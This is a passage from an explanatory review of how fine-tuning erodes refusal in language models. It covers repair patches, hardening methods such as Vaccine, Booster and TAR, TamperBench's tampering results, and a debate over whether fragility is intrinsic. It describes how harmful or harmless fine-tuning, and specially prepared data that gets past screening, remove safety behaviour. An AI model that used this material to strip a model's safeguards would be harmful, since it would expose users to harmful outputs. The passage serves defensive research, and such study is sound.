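Other explanations are possible. Removing refusal from the starting model may have caused damage that the patch hid but didn't repair. The harmless conversations also came from Magpie, a dataset generated by aligned models, so they may have resembled what the original Llama already wrote and changed that model little. A useful control would be to repair the same starting model with ordinary refusals and then train it on the same conversations. Until someone runs this control, it is unclear whether patches that teach refusal are equally easy to remove.

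A repair can also fail without further training if the system prompt changes. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), repaired models had attack success rates of 2.4–30.9% when tested with the system prompt used during the repair. With a different system prompt, the rates rose for every method, reaching 24.1% for RESTA and 42.3% for a method called rollback. A provider that lets customers write their own system prompts should test repairs with several different prompts.

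### Who controls the weights?

A provider that hosts a model can reapply a safety patch each time a customer trains the model and never release the unpatched version, so the patch doesn't need to survive further training. *SafeGene* (2026) is designed for models that customers update repeatedly. It builds a reusable safety patch from the differences between aligned and damaged models, and adjusts only a few coefficients for each new model.

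A provider that hosts the model can also avoid some of the degradation seen over the five rounds by storing the customer's weights and the patch separately and combining them only in the copy it runs. When the customer brings more data, the provider continues training from the unpatched weights, so old repairs don't accumulate. Damage from the customer's own data could still build up, but the provider could prevent that by retraining the original aligned model on all the data at once, which would cost more.

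Fine-tuning services need to test the trained model even if they screen the customer's data. Hossain and colleagues note that specially prepared data can get past this screening, as happened in the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary harmless data can also weaken refusal, and a filter for harmful content isn't designed to block it.

None of this helps when someone with open weights wants harmful answers. That person can leave out a patch that is a separate file, a prefix or a side network, and may be able to remove one merged into the weights by training the model further. Patches are still useful for open models, because an honest developer who accidentally weakens refusal can apply one. But only changes made before release can hinder deliberate misuse, which is why Hossain and colleagues concentrate on *hardening*, or training a model in advance so that later changes do less damage.

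### Three ways to harden a model

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) trains a model to refuse even when something disturbs its activations. Huang, Hu and Liu found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's activations for the safety examples it learned from, and that more harmful data shifts them further. They suspected that this drift breaks the alignment, so each step of their safety training has two passes. The first pass finds the shift of a fixed size ρ that would raise the safety loss most, ρ · g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. If g is (3, 4) and ρ is 2, the shift is (1.2, 1.6). The second pass applies this shift and trains the model to refuse despite it. In their own tests, Vaccine reduced harmful answers by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary alignment, and task accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. Storing the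 shifts for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) applies them only to selected layers.

*Booster* (2024) tries to make harmful answers harder to learn. During safety alignment, it measures the loss on harmful answers, simulates a small harmful update and measures the loss again. It then trains the model both to refuse and to keep the difference small. For example, if the simulated update lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.2, the model has learned a lot from it, and the penalty is proportional to the drop of 0.8. After this training, the same update might lower the loss only from 3.0 to 2.9. Harmful examples in a customer's data should then have less effect at each fine-tuning step, though a customer who trains for long enough could still teach the model to give harmful answers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Booster with Vaccine, because Booster protects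 the weights and Vaccine protects the activations.

TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance", simulates much longer damage. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned copies of a model for 64 steps at a time and measured how well the damaged copies still refused. They then updated the undamaged model:

θ ← θ − η · (λ · g_damaged + g_useful)

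Here g_damaged is the gradient of the safety loss at the damaged weights, λ sets how much that gradient counts, and g_useful is the gradient of a loss that preserves ordinary abilities. Using g_damaged to update the original weights is an approximation that avoids calculating how each of the 64 steps depends on the starting weights. TRACE also trains against simulated damage, but it puts the result in a patch for use afterward, whereas TAR builds it into the model.

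TAR's own results for refusal were modest. After five kinds of harmful fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even before the harmful fine-tuning, TAR had lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR did better at keeping a model from regaining knowledge about dangerous subjects. After fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge, accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. But TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

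### TamperBench's results

Developers of hardening methods have often tested them against only a few kinds of damage. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training steps or more, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred.

TamperBench (February 2026) searched for the most damaging settings for each model and each of nine kinds of tampering. It counted only settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth, which excludes tampering that leaves the model unable to give useful answers of any kind. All 21 models in the main comparison scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one kind of tampering. The 21 included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of the hardening methods.

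Hossain and colleagues also re-implemented seven hardening methods and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD hardly helped. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the score for the unhardened model.
- Targeted Vaccine and CTRL ruined the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing among ten options. Average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.
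- TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

TAR's developers had released their own hardened Llama, which did somewhat better. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18%, compared with 45%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

These tests are deliberately severe, and several of the methods were designed for milder ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a weaker test, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR for it. They searched again for the most damaging settings against the hardened models. Booster lowered harmfulness after this training from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.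 After full-strength harmful fine-tuning, models hardened with any version of either method still had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

The weaker test resembles what a hosted model might face, since the provider can limit how long customers train and filter out most of the openly harmful data. Hardening may therefore be more useful to fine-tuning services than to developers of open models, who have no other protection against deliberate misuse. A provider can also combine hardening with repair, but hardening can make the model that every customer starts from less useful, while a repair affects only the models that receive it.

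Most of the tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters, but larger models were no safer in a more limited test. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83, where a higher score is less safe.

### Is fragility unavoidable?

Springer and colleagues argue that fragility is a property of gradient descent, "not a bug to be patched." In the theory behind their fourth-power law, training on harmless data bends toward the directions that affect refusal. They therefore expect defenses that only restrict the initial direction of training to fail, and conclude that better defenses must account for curvature.

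TamperBench's results fit the view that fragility is very hard to remove, but they don't show that curvature is the reason. The methods might fail because they prepared the models for too few kinds of damage. Fragility also varies more than the word "intrinsic" suggests. Training on the same 400 harmless conversations left the original Llama almost unchanged but removed nearly all the safety of the patched versions, even though all of these models learned by gradient descent.

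The theory also describes how damage happens, not how hard it is to reverse, so a model can be permanently fragile and still easy to repair. If refusal depends strongly on a few directions, a small weight update in those directions could restore it as easily as another removed it. This would fit the results of Guo and colleagues, who needed only 10 to 50 safety examples to undo damage from training on harmless data.

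For hosted models, repair that takes little compute and can be repeated looks like the more practical goal. The provider doesn't have to make the model less fragile if it can detect and repair the damage before anyone uses it. But it has to test the model after every round of training, because a repair that worked on one customer's model may fail on the next, and an unnecessary repair may do harm. Such repair is much less reassuring for open-weight models, because whoever trains the model last determines whether it refuses harmful requests.

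A careful provider could probably do better than the five-round experiment suggests, because the experiment used harmful data every time and merged each repair into the weights. A more realistic test would train a model on a series of harmless customer datasets and compare merging a new repair after each one with keeping a single patch separate and adding it only to the copy in use. If the separate patch kept the model safe and useful over many rounds, a hosted service would have little need for a patch that survives further training.
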